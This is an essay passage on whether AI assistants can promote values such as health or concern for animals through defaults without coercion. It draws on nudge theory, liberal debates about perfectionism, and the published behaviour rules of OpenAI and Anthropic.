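# Defaults and nudges in AI systems: can a value be promoted without coercion?

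## Background: nudges, defaults and the dispute about promoting the good

A default is what happens unless the user asks for something else. AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer requests in ordinary language) have many defaults. An assistant asked for a dinner recipe may suggest one with meat or one without, and an assistant asked for help with a proof may write it out or start with a hint. Some defaults favour a particular value, such as health, learning, honesty or concern for animals, and the user can usually change them by asking. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have debated setting such defaults in pension plans, canteens and public policy since the early 2000s, and most of their vocabulary also applies to assistants.

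### Terms

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing, such as the order of dishes along a canteen counter. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. It applies broadly. Smith and McPherson (2009), in *Nudging for Equality*, count both the doctor who describes a treatment and the legislator who designs a tax form as choice architects.

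A nudge is a feature of choice architecture (the way options are presented) that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their cost. For example, printing the sugar content in bold on a food packet makes shoppers who are watching their diet more likely to put the packet back, but nobody pays more or loses the chance to buy it.

Writers disagree about whether a nudge has to be intended. Thaler and Sunstein define nudges by their effects, so an arrangement that nobody planned can count as one. In *Nudging for Liberals* (2015), the political philosopher Andrés Moles reserves the word for deliberate influences. One of his reasons is that people owe more justification for what they intend than for what they cause by accident. The difference matters for AI assistants, which can pick up habits in training that nobody at the company chose. Such a habit influences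 users just as much as a chosen one would. Once the company has noticed the habit and left it in place, its effect is hard to call an accident.

One example illustrates the remaining terms, which are default, override and active choice. When American tax law changed so that employees could pay for workplace parking out of pre-tax income, the University of Chicago made this the default by telling staff that payroll would deduct parking costs that way unless they objected. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003), who worked there, suspect that if employees had instead needed to return a form to get the pre-tax deduction, many of the faculty, probably including themselves, would still not have returned it. An employee who asked payroll for after-tax deductions would have made an override, which is any act by which a user replaces a default. With an assistant,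 an override may be a changed setting or a remark in the conversation. If payroll had refused to process anyone's parking until that person chose one option, the university would have used active choice, a design with no default, in which the user must choose before going on.

### Libertarian paternalism

Parking is an easy case, since everyone seems to gain by the switch. Sunstein and Thaler used it, along with retirement saving, to argue for a more general position they called libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because they think people should generally be free to opt out of whatever an institution arranges for them. It is paternalist because they also think employers, shops and governments may legitimately steer people towards their own welfare, even when the choice affects no one else.

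Thaler and Sunstein's definition of welfare changed slightly between works. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, a short companion piece for economists, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) wanted "better off" measured "as objectively as possible" and warned that people do not always choose what is good for them. In *Nudge*, the aim is instead to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This standard defers more to the chooser, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Sunstein still uses it as the test of a good nudge in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*.

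Thaler and Sunstein begin by attacking the assumption that people nearly always choose in their own best interest. In one study they cite, employees brought in their retirement account statements and looked at the likely retirement income from three portfolios marked only A, B and C. One was their own, and the other two copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This is decent evidence that people gain little from picking investments for themselves, though the employees were volunteers and most people have little practice at investing. Thaler and Sunstein accept that practice matters, and expect people to choose much better among ice cream flavours than among medical treatments.

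Sunstein and Thaler then argue that paternalism need not involve coercion. A school canteen that puts the fruit before the desserts forces nobody to eat an apple, and few parents would complain. They ask whether the case is fundamentally different if the customers are adults. They clearly expect the answer to be no, but much of the later philosophical criticism comes from people who think the difference is fundamental.

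Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge that freedom to opt out comes in degrees. A law that fines drivers for not wearing seat belts is not libertarian, but it gets closer as the expected fine approaches zero. An employer could enrol staff in a pension automatically but require a waiting period and a talk with an adviser before anyone leaves. Staff would still be formally free to opt out, but doing so would be harder. Sunstein and Thaler use "minimal paternalism" only for a default that is set to influence behaviour and that people can leave with little or no burden. Most value-promoting defaults in AI assistants would fit this definition if they are as easy to override as they seem.

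Both coercive paternalists and antipaternalists oppose this position. Coercive paternalists think that evidence of human error supports bans and mandates, while antipaternalists think it supports at most efforts to teach people to choose better. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) now treats the choice among the three positions as depending on circumstances. Nudges have the advantage where people differ in what suits them. The welfare case for coercion gets stronger where all or most people make the same mistake, and leaving people alone makes sense where they are well informed and free of bias.

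### Someone has to pick

The claim in this argument that applies most directly to software is that some default is often unavoidable. As Sunstein puts it, "No website lacks a design." An employer with a pension plan likewise needs a rule for the worker who never returns the form. People tend not to recognize a default they have grown used to. Thaler and Sunstein point out that no law of nature sets that worker's contribution at zero, even though paying the whole wage as current income feels like doing nothing. In a draft of the longer article, Sunstein and Thaler extend the point to law with a passage in which the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed argue that when the victim of a car accident bears the loss, it is because the state has given the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability.

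Asking people to make an active choice can sometimes avoid the need for a default. Sunstein and Thaler argue that active choice is itself a design an employer can select, and that it is partly paternalistic because many employees would rather not choose. An AI assistant could ask every user about meat before offering a recipe, but it would become useless if it asked about length, tone, reading level, units of measurement and every other open matter before each answer. Someone at the company therefore has to decide which questions are worth the interruption.

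Another option is to give people whatever they would have chosen anyway, which works where they have firm preferences. Sunstein and Thaler argue that in some cases people don't have them. If diners take more of whatever comes first in the line, the canteen director cannot discover the right order by asking what diners would take.

Someone must therefore choose a default, and declining to think about it is also a choice. But this does little to settle which default to choose. One of the strategies Sunstein and Thaler list for their canteen director is to arrange the food to make customers as obese as possible. She has to put the food in some order, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for choosing this one. A default has to be justified by the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives.

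The argument also does not quite establish its proponents' claim that paternalism is unavoidable. By their own definition, a policy is paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of making the affected people better off. A director who arranges the dishes to keep the queue moving cannot avoid influencing what people eat, but she does not have that goal. A contributor to Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that the new paternalists "regularly present paternalism as inevitable", and this complaint about wording seems right. The same writer made a more speculative prediction that a run of small steps could make compulsory enrolment look like a reasonable middle position, much as smoking bans had spread from aeroplanes to bars.

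Sunstein and Thaler treat plainly optional influences separately. The director has to put the desserts somewhere, but she does not have to move them to another part of the room so that diners must get up a second time. Likewise, an assistant asked for a recipe has to offer some recipe, but it does not have to add a paragraph on saturated fat or on the lives of broiler chickens. A company that wants such a paragraph needs an argument other than "some default was necessary".

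### Paternalism and perfectionism

A pension default and a default in favour of high culture can look alike, since both let people opt out and both work through those who don't, but the reasons for them differ. An employer who enrols staff automatically believes that most of them would join if they thought about it and got round to the paperwork. A broadcaster's managers who make its app open on opera because they believe opera belongs to a better life than game shows do are ranking ways of life, and they would keep that ranking even if no viewer shared it.

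Part of the dispute over whether nudges are paternalistic is about what the word means. Moles, drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Quong, defines paternalism roughly as acting to improve someone's welfare because one doubts that they will manage it well themselves. Quong argues that such doubt fails to treat people as free and equal. The 2005 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* required interference with a person against their will, and a default that anyone can leave hardly counts under that definition. Thaler and Sunstein require only the goal of making people better off.

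Perfectionism is the view that an institution may promote ways of life because they are intrinsically better. It does not have to be paternalistic. A government might subsidise opera because opera is excellent, without having any opinion about how well its citizens run their lives. Sunstein and Thaler avoid perfectionism. In a footnote to the longer article, they ask whether people do better to marry young or to live together for a long time first, say that evidence alone will not settle such questions, and decline to take sides in reasonable disputes about what welfare is. Their defence of the pension default therefore does not extend to a default that promotes opera for its excellence, which would need other premises.

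Anti-perfectionists hold that institutions with power over people must not act on contested judgements about the good life. The best-known argument for this view comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He observed that in a free society, people who think carefully and argue in good faith still end up with different religions, ideals of character and ideas of what makes a life worth living. He took this disagreement to be the normal result of free thinking rather than a sign of faulty reasoning. If so, a state that acts on one of these ideals exercises power over citizens for reasons that many of them could reasonably reject. He concluded that the state should rely on reasons that all of them could be expected to accept as free and equal citizens. Moles gives the example of a government that promotes family life because it considers family life intrinsically worthwhile. Anti-perfectionists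 say that a state should not act for this kind of reason, even if the judgement is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that the most influential critics of perfectionism grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some ways of life are better than others, but deny that the state may act on that ranking. Perfectionists such as the philosopher Joseph Raz reply that valuable forms of life need political support and that strict neutrality would endanger much of the culture that people cherish. Both sides are arguing about the state. The maker of an AI assistant is usually a company, which cannot tax or imprison anyone, so a further argument is needed to show that the same restraint applies to it.

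### Three purposes of a value-promoting default

Defaults that promote a value do so for one of three purposes, and the arguments for and against them change with the purpose.

Some defaults serve the user's own aims. A student tells an assistant that she has a calculus exam on Friday and pastes in a practice problem, and the assistant offers a hint before the solution. She wants to pass, and working the problem herself will probably help. "As judged by themselves" is the natural test for this kind of default, and the main risk is that the assistant misjudges what the student wants. She may have already solved the problem and only want to check her answer.

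Other defaults are meant to benefit animals or people other than the user. For example, an assistant might suggest a meatless recipe unless the user mentions meat, because its makers care about farm animals. This may do the user no good, so the user's own welfare cannot justify it. Sunstein and Thaler recognised this possibility early and called it libertarian benevolence. Their example is a scheme in which workers commit part of their future pay rises to charity. They noted that employers could abuse it more easily than a savings plan, because the money leaves the worker and might go to causes the employer favours. Smith and McPherson argue more broadly that choice architects can promote values such as liberty and equality as well as the chooser's welfare. Moles appeals to duty. He argues that people ought to help fight poverty, that forcing them to donate would be wrong, and that a nudge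 makes them more likely to do freely what they ought to do. On that basis, he would accept fair-trade products as the default in a cafeteria. The argument depends on the strength of the duty, and many users will dispute that they have any duty to farm animals.

The remaining defaults favour one way of living as better than others. Suppose a user asks for help weighing a job offer abroad, and the assistant leans towards staying near parents and siblings because its makers think a life centred on family is better. The anti-perfectionist objection applies in full here, because the user has not said that family matters most to him and no third party has a claim on his decision.

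A default's purpose depends on the reason for setting it, and the same default can be set for different reasons. A company might make its assistant blunt about the flaws in a user's business plan because the user wants the business to survive, because investors would otherwise lose their money, or because the company admires people who face hard truths. Defaults that promote health can also have different purposes. Moles imagines a smoker named Robin, who judges the pleasure worth the risk and does not regret smoking when he later gets cancer. A default that discourages smoking serves the aims of most smokers who wish they could stop. For Robin, it needs either a different justification or an easy way to opt out.

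Robin can refuse the advice, and the man with the job offer can tell the assistant to leave his family out of it. Sunstein and Thaler think some types of paternalism should be acceptable "to even the most ardent libertarian" when there is no coercion. But they were defending help with the chooser's own welfare, and the anti-perfectionist objection need not be about coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version of state neutrality that forbids the state to promote the good "either coercively or non-coercively" without the consent of those under its authority. This leaves open whether the freedom to override a default removes the objection to promoting a contested value or answers only the charge of coercion.

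## How a value becomes a default in an AI assistant

Users can undo some defaults by asking and cannot change others at all, so how far the freedom to override settles the question of coercion depends partly on where a default comes from. Suppose a user types "give me a quick dinner recipe" and mentions no diet. The assistant has to choose a dish, and it may well offer garlic chicken. Some people who care about farm animals want assistants to offer a plant-based dish in such cases, be open about why, and let anyone who wants meat ask for it. Leaving aside whether a company should do this, someone could set such a default at any of five layers.

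| Layer | Who sets it | What the user can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that makes the model | Only the answers that result | The company, by training again |
| Rules of conduct | The same company | The text, if the company publishes it | The company |
| Instructions from the deploying business | Whoever builds the app | Usually nothing | That business, within the model maker's limits |
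| Product settings | The app's maker picks the starting point | The menu | The user and the app's maker |
| The single reply | The model, working from all of the above | The reply, but not what it leaves out | The user, by asking again |

### Training

A language model, the program underneath an assistant, first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. Its maker then trains it further to give the kinds of answer the maker prefers. If most quick dinners in the collection contain meat or fish, and the people or programs grading the answers have no instruction about animals, the model will tend to suggest meat or fish when asked for a quick dinner. Probably nobody chose this default at either stage.

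A company that wants a particular default cannot guarantee that training will produce it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several ways training can fail. Training can teach behaviour that contradicts the company's own rules, and it can never cover every situation users bring. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

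Training a model on a narrow behaviour can also change its broader character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of teaching its model Claude to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model would generalise from this and become an entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, training a model to answer every recipe request with a tofu dish might produce one that corrects people's tastes in general.

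### The rules OpenAI publishes

Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. The newest edition, dated 29 October 2026, has five underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (businesses and programmers who build apps on its models) direct their apps within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

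The new edition includes an updated account of which instructions win in a conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the older text and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". The basic scheme appears in the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), where every instruction has one of five levels of authority and a higher level beats a lower one:

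- Root rules bind everyone, and no message in a conversation can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping with catastrophic or direct physical harm.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers and users cannot change them.
- Developer instructions come from whoever built the app. OpenAI also writes some defaults at this level, which developers can replace.
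- User instructions are the user's own requests, together with defaults that give way only if a user or developer explicitly asks.
- Guidelines are defaults that also give way to context, without anyone having to ask.

OpenAI illustrates the last level with a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing even though the user has not mentioned it. Background knowledge and the user's history can also lift a guideline. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so they need an explicit override. OpenAI explains that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it, which keeps the change visible. The October 2026 edition keeps this protection. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that people can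 explicitly request a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer this from what it thinks they want to hear.

OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". The reasoning seems to be that OpenAI's opinion counts for less when users can override it without having to say much. This is sensible for swearing and sentence length. But when a user's history can override a guideline, the model has to guess from that history what she wants, and a wrong guess may give her something that neither she nor OpenAI would have chosen.

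OpenAI wrote down defaults to make its models' behavior more predictable. Someone who asks for code might want a long explanation or only code that runs, and a model that decided afresh each time would be harder to predict. In the 2026 edition, however, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, which leaves the model to infer more of what each user wants. According to Infobae, the company argues that the style of a reply should follow the user's preferences, language and culture, as judged from their comments and context.

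Several of OpenAI's statements count against a plant-based default. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI also treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want models to pursue it on their own initiative. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the reply opens with ethical questions instead.

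A company that won't let its model moralise about tobacco is unlikely to want a paragraph on broiler chickens above a recipe. Suggesting a chickpea curry without comment is a harder case, since the reply doesn't preach. Supporters of this default would add that suggesting garlic chicken also favours certain values, namely convenience and the customs of the majority. They are right that chicken isn't neutral, but choosing chickpeas for the animals' sake is deliberate steering, which OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

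### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on rules. It published its current constitution in January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the announcement, describes the document as a crucial part of how the company trains Claude. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the constitution is 84 pages long, and more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read. The company keeps a short list of things Claude must never do and otherwise tries to explain its reasons, hoping that Claude will judge unforeseen cases well.

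Anthropic defines Claude's default behaviour as how it behaves "absent other instructions". Businesses that build on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can change that behaviour within Anthropic's policies. For example, a fiction-writing site can permit depictions of violence, and a firm can restrict Claude to tasks related to its product. Users can make further changes within the limits operators set. Operators can loosen those limits, up to their own permissions, or tighten them, for instance by preventing users from changing the language of the replies. Anthropic finds it difficult to decide how much latitude to give users, because it has to weigh their wellbeing and the potential for harm against their autonomy and the risk of being too paternalistic.

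Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should attempt the fix her way. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to her long-term flourishing. These aims can collide when people rely on an assistant, so Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance "a person would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her programming, a hint may serve her better than a solution. This standard is close to Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves", except that it depends on the judgement the person would make after reflection, which the model has to estimate.

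Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose its own idea of the good on individuals. For example, people often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and encouraging genuine connection as care. This list still reflects a view of the good life, but a modest one that few users will dispute, though someone content to live in solitude might.

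What a user eats for dinner is surely her own choice, so if she asks for chicken, she should get chicken. If she hasn't stated a preference, the constitution's general principles can support different meals. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the world beyond the user, which might favour lentils, and to avoid paternalism, which might favour whatever she most likely expects. An operator could settle the matter with one line of instructions. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the model learned in training.

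### What stays out of the user's reach

Both companies rule out help with the worst harms, such as biological weapons, whatever the user or the deploying business says. Few people would call this a contested view of the good life. But OpenAI's October 2025 edition added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as supporting people's connection to the wider world, even when someone sees the assistant as a companion. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and as a root rule it remained in force even for an adult who had thought about it and preferred an AI's company.

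This rule promotes a value and users cannot override it, so OpenAI cannot defend it by saying that they are free to change it. It would have to argue that the rule prevents harm, or that human company matters enough to insist on. Anthropic pursues much the same end by relying on Claude's judgement. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in her life. A user can probably change this behaviour more than she could a root rule, but she will find it harder to predict how much. Anthropic concedes that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to identify.

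Users of either company's models are also bound by the deploying business's decisions, although Anthropic gives users some entitlements that no operator can remove. The documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and actual behavior can differ. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution all of the time, the Harvard Gazette reported. OpenAI likewise acknowledges, in a statement that appears in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. A user may therefore encounter a default that nobody wrote down, or ask for a change that the rules allow and not get it.

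### The deploying business and the settings menu

Many people use a model through another firm's app. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first edition, gives an example in which a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and to give hints without the full solution. If the pupil asks for the answer, the developer's instruction takes precedence. The school or software firm can change this default, but for the pupil it is a fixed rule that can't be changed by asking.

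Users often don't know that such instructions exist because, as OpenAI notes, they typically see only their own messages and the assistant's replies. Anthropic asks Claude to follow even odd-looking restrictions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, such as an airline that doesn't want its assistant to discuss the weather. The assistant should at least tell a customer who asks about the weather that it can't discuss it. A default gives users no such signal. If a supermarket tells its assistant to favour this week's offers, a shopper who wants a quick dinner gets a suggestion of pork chops and can't tell that an instruction shaped it. A vegan society could just as easily have its app suggest only plant-based meals.

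OpenAI justifies giving developers wide latitude on the grounds that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. But switching apps is different from overriding a default, and the option to switch does little for a pupil whose school chose the app.

Users have the most obvious control at the settings layer. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. Other settings include study modes, which favour hints over finished answers, and reminders to take a break. OpenAI still chooses the starting point, and in January 2026 it made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational.

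A setting can also change after a user has chosen it, as happened that month. OpenAI lowered the standard thinking time, which is how long the model works on a question before answering, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake it also lowered the "Extended" option, so people who had deliberately chosen longer thinking got less of it under the same label. OpenAI didn't restore the option until 4 February, more than three weeks later.

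Memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, is both a setting and a source of new defaults. Infobae describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. When suggesting a recipe, the model could similarly say, "you said you were eating less meat, so this one uses lentils". Without that explanation, she could not tell whether the choice of lentils came from her own remark, a company rule or chance.

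### Making plant-based the default

A company that wanted plant-based recipes as the default would start by writing a rule, such as "If someone asks for a recipe and nothing suggests a preference, offer a plant-based one and mention that a version with meat is available." In OpenAI's scheme, the level assigned to the rule matters as much as its wording. At the guideline level, an implicit request is enough to override the rule, so a user who asks for "something like my grandmother's Sunday ragù" would get a recipe with meat. At the user level, only an explicit request counts, so she might get a lentil ragù unless she asks for beef. At the root level, she could not get a beef recipe even if she asked, so the rule would no longer be a default.

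The company would then train the model on the rule. One common method is to collect many recipe requests, generate several replies to each, have people or another model mark which reply fits the rule best, and adjust the model to make such replies more likely. Some of the requests would have to mention chicken thighs in the fridge, so that the model also learned when not to apply the default. Afterwards, the company would test how often a request with no further details produces a plant-based dish and how often a request for chicken produces chicken. OpenAI already publishes test scenarios of this kind for its Spec.

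A more ambitious version would skip the recipe rule and have the graders prefer, on every topic, the reply that shows more consideration for animals and the environment. The company would then not need separate rules for leather shoes, fishing trips and flights. But the default would be much harder to override, because users can hardly ask to reverse changes that even the company can't identify.

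The quickest method is for the company to add a line about recipes to the system message, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. This requires no training, and the company can delete the line the same afternoon. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but that promise may not cover a dinner suggestion, which isn't a claim of fact. The 2025 Spec also commits the company to further transparency when it adapts behaviour in significant ways. Secretly favouring chickpea recipes for the animals' sake would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

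The form of the reply is also a choice. The model could give a chickpea curry alone, a curry with a note on swapping in chicken, or two full recipes with the curry first. All three favour plants, but only the last gives the user a complete meat recipe without her having to ask. A sentence explaining the choice would make the default easier to notice, but it would also sound a little like the lecture both companies say they want to avoid.

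### Undoing it

The user can undo the default once by saying "with chicken, please". Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, that should be enough, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The change should also last for the rest of the conversation, since OpenAI tells its models to assume, when in doubt, that earlier context is still relevant. But once a conversation outgrows what the model can process, ChatGPT may cut older material, which could include her request for chicken, and she may not know which parts are gone.

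To undo the default permanently, she has to save an instruction such as "I eat meat, suggest whatever is quickest" in her settings or the assistant's memory, because otherwise each new conversation starts from the default again. This should work if the recipe rule is a guideline, but it may not if the rule is a user-level one. An explicit request can override a user-level rule, but OpenAI also committed in 2025 to letting customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT override only guidelines, and a saved instruction could count as an explicit request or as customisation. A company that wanted the permanent opt-out to work reliably would do better to make the rule a guideline.

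Even then, her saved instruction applies only to one account with one company. The supermarket's app has no access to it, though the app may run on the same model. The model also changes. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, and a newer model may give the same instruction more or less weight.

To undo a default, a user also has to realise that it exists. Someone who asks for a quick dinner and gets a good chickpea curry has little reason to suspect that the assistant followed a rule in choosing it, and may never think to ask for chicken.

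## The anti-perfectionist charge and the reply that nobody is forced

Suppose a user does know about a default and can undo it with a sentence. He may still object to it. Take the man with the job offer abroad, whose assistant leans towards family because its makers think a life centred on family is better. An anti-perfectionist could bring this charge against the company:

1. People who think carefully and argue in good faith disagree about what makes a life good.
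2. An institution with power over people should not promote a view of the good life that some of them could reasonably reject.
3. Someone could reasonably reject the view that a life centred on family is better than one spent building a career abroad.
4. A company that sets this default because it holds that view is promoting it.
5. So the company, if it has that kind of power, should not set the default for that reason.

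The obvious reply is that the default forces nobody, since the man can override it, or read the advice and take the job anyway.

Whether this answers the charge depends on what makes it wrong to promote a contested view. If the wrong is that people are forced, or at least pushed hard, into living by somebody else's ideal, an easy override largely answers the charge. But if the wrong is that the company acted on a reason it had no right to act on, the override doesn't help, because the company's reason for setting the default is the same whether or not the man changes the setting.

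### Force and reasons

Liberal philosophers have made the charge in both forms. The version that starts from force holds roughly that coercing people for their own good is wrong because people should direct their own lives, that people disagree about the good life, and that the state is a coercive institution, so it should not act on any view of the good life. This is Quong's reconstruction, as it appears in Colburn's *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (2012). Quong set out the argument to criticise it, objecting in part that it cannot rule out subsidies, advertising and other incentives that leave people's autonomy intact. For the same reason, it would not rule out most defaults.

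The philosopher Gerald Gaus also bases his argument on the state's use of force, but he reaches a much stricter conclusion. As Mang (2013) explains in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Gaus thinks that political power is unavoidably coercive, and that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. He gives the example of smoking. Citizens may all value health and still disagree about whether the pleasure is worth the illness, so not all of them have a conclusive reason to accept anti-smoking policies. Hardly any policy that promotes a way of life could pass this test. But Gaus sets such a strict test because governments coerce people. An assistant doesn't coerce anyone by suggesting a lentil recipe, so his argument gives no reason to hold the suggestion to the same standard.

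Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong’s Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, describes Quong's view as holding that the state may not promote or discourage ways of life because of their inherent value. This applies to subsidies and free museums as much as to bans, so the view does not depend on force.

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer gives an example of how promoting a value without force can still offend, which Tahzib (2019) discusses in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*. A village busybody hands out boxes of homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Nobody has to eat the fudge, and it is delicious. Kramer objects that how her neighbours live is none of her business, and he thinks a state that tries to improve its citizens has the same mentality. Tahzib replies that this begs the question against people who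 believe the state has a duty to improve its citizens, since such a duty would make how they live the state's business. To use this reply, an AI company would have to claim a duty to improve its users, and I suspect few users would agree that it has one.

The distinction between force and reasons also helps answer the complaint that a chicken default isn't neutral either. Defenders of state neutrality have long faced a similar complaint, because every law makes some ways of life easier than others. Tahzib notes that they usually reply that they want a law's justification to be neutral, not its effects. By that standard, a company that suggests chicken because most people ask for it has a neutral justification, while a company that suggests chickpeas because it thinks a vegetarian life is nobler does not. Tahzib rejects neutrality as an ideal, but he thinks it concerns effects and intentions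 as well as justifications, so on his account the chicken default isn't fully neutral either.

### Raz's case for promotion without force

Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for letting the state promote good ways of life without forcing anyone into them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he starts from the ideal of a person who is part author of his own life. Raz thinks this authorship is good only if the person spends his life on something worthwhile. Authorship also requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, since a man with only one job open to him and nothing to do on his days off has little control over how his life goes. Raz concludes that people owe it to one another to keep such options available, and that governments can carry out this duty for them by subsidising valuable activities, running parks and protecting cultural heritage.

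Raz accepts a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may coerce people only to prevent harm, so it may not force them away from options just because they are worthless. Colburn lays out Raz's reasoning in two steps. First, we should not reduce people's ability to choose good things in order to stop them choosing bad ones. Second, state coercion in practice always reduces that ability. Imprisoning a gambler, for instance, also keeps him from going to choir practice. Quong objects that the second step is true only of clumsy coercion. If a government could block only the bad option, Raz's argument would no longer rule that out.

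Raz's case fits subsidies better than defaults. A subsidy can preserve an option that might otherwise disappear, such as an opera house. A default that opens a broadcaster's app on opera adds nothing to the app's contents, and an assistant that leans towards family gives the man no new way of being close to his parents. It only reorders the options he already had. Raz's argument is much better support for making an assistant able to help with many kinds of life than for having it lean towards one.

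A default could affect the range of options itself in one way. Billingham points out that everyone's separate choices together determine what is available to each person, so sensible individual choices can leave everybody with a narrower range. If enough people stop going to the theatre, it closes for those who still liked it. An assistant that gives millions of people the same suggestion might speed up this narrowing, and one that sometimes suggested the neglected option might slow it down. This would be a Razian argument for varied defaults rather than a single favourite.

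### Whether promotion manipulates

Quong's first objection to Raz is that promoting a value without force manipulates people. Raz cannot dismiss this, because he thinks manipulation damages autonomy as coercion does. He wrote that "coercion and manipulation subject the will of one person to that of another".

Quong argues that subsidies are manipulative, using an account of manipulation from the philosopher Robert Nozick. On this account, someone manipulates you if he intentionally changes the situation in which you choose to get you to choose something you otherwise wouldn't, and you preferred the situation as it was. Suppose a government takes £20 from each citizen to make opera tickets cheaper. Most citizens would rather have kept the £20 and decided for themselves how to use it. The government has put them in a situation they would not have picked to get them to go to the opera.

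Billingham defends Raz by challenging the moral starting point of Quong's objection. Quong accepts that an intervention manipulates only if the situation before it was morally acceptable. But if people have a duty to provide one another with worthwhile options, a citizen who keeps the £20 is keeping money he owes. He has no more been manipulated than a man whose employer deducts his child support. Billingham adds that this reply works only if the options would be missing without the state, which Quong denies.

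A default involves no tax, so it lacks even the indirect coercion that Mang finds in tax-funded promotion. It works through attention and inertia instead. A user who wants something else has to notice what she has been given and say so, and a user who does nothing gets what the company prefers. This meets the first two parts of Nozick's test, because the company intentionally changes the user's situation and hopes to change her choice. The remaining part depends on which situation she would prefer, but there is no obvious earlier situation to compare with, since she had no recipe until the assistant offered one.

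The fairest comparison is probably with an assistant that suggests whatever the user would most likely want. A woman who was hoping for chicken would prefer that assistant, so for her the chickpea default counts as manipulation under Nozick's test, even though she only has to type a few words to change it. A woman who has been meaning to eat less meat may prefer the chickpea default, in which case it does not manipulate her. The same default can therefore manipulate some users and not others, and the company will seldom know which.

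Raz's reply about the starting point can also be used when a default bears on a duty to others. Someone who believes that we have duties to farm animals can say that the chicken default was never an acceptable starting point, just as Raz says of the untaxed £20. Many people will dispute those duties, but the reply would apply if they exist. It doesn't apply to the family default, because the man doesn't owe it to anyone to stay at home (unless, say, he has a parent who depends on him).

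In another respect a default looks worse than a subsidy. A cheaper ticket gives a citizen a reason to go to the opera, which she can weigh against a dull libretto, but an assistant mentioning lentils first doesn't in itself give a user a reason to eat them. She may take it as a recommendation, as Moles notes people often do with defaults when they are unsure. Then she has a reason of sorts, but she may think the assistant recommended lentils because they are quick and tasty, when the company chose them for the sake of animals.

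### Whether promotion is paternalist

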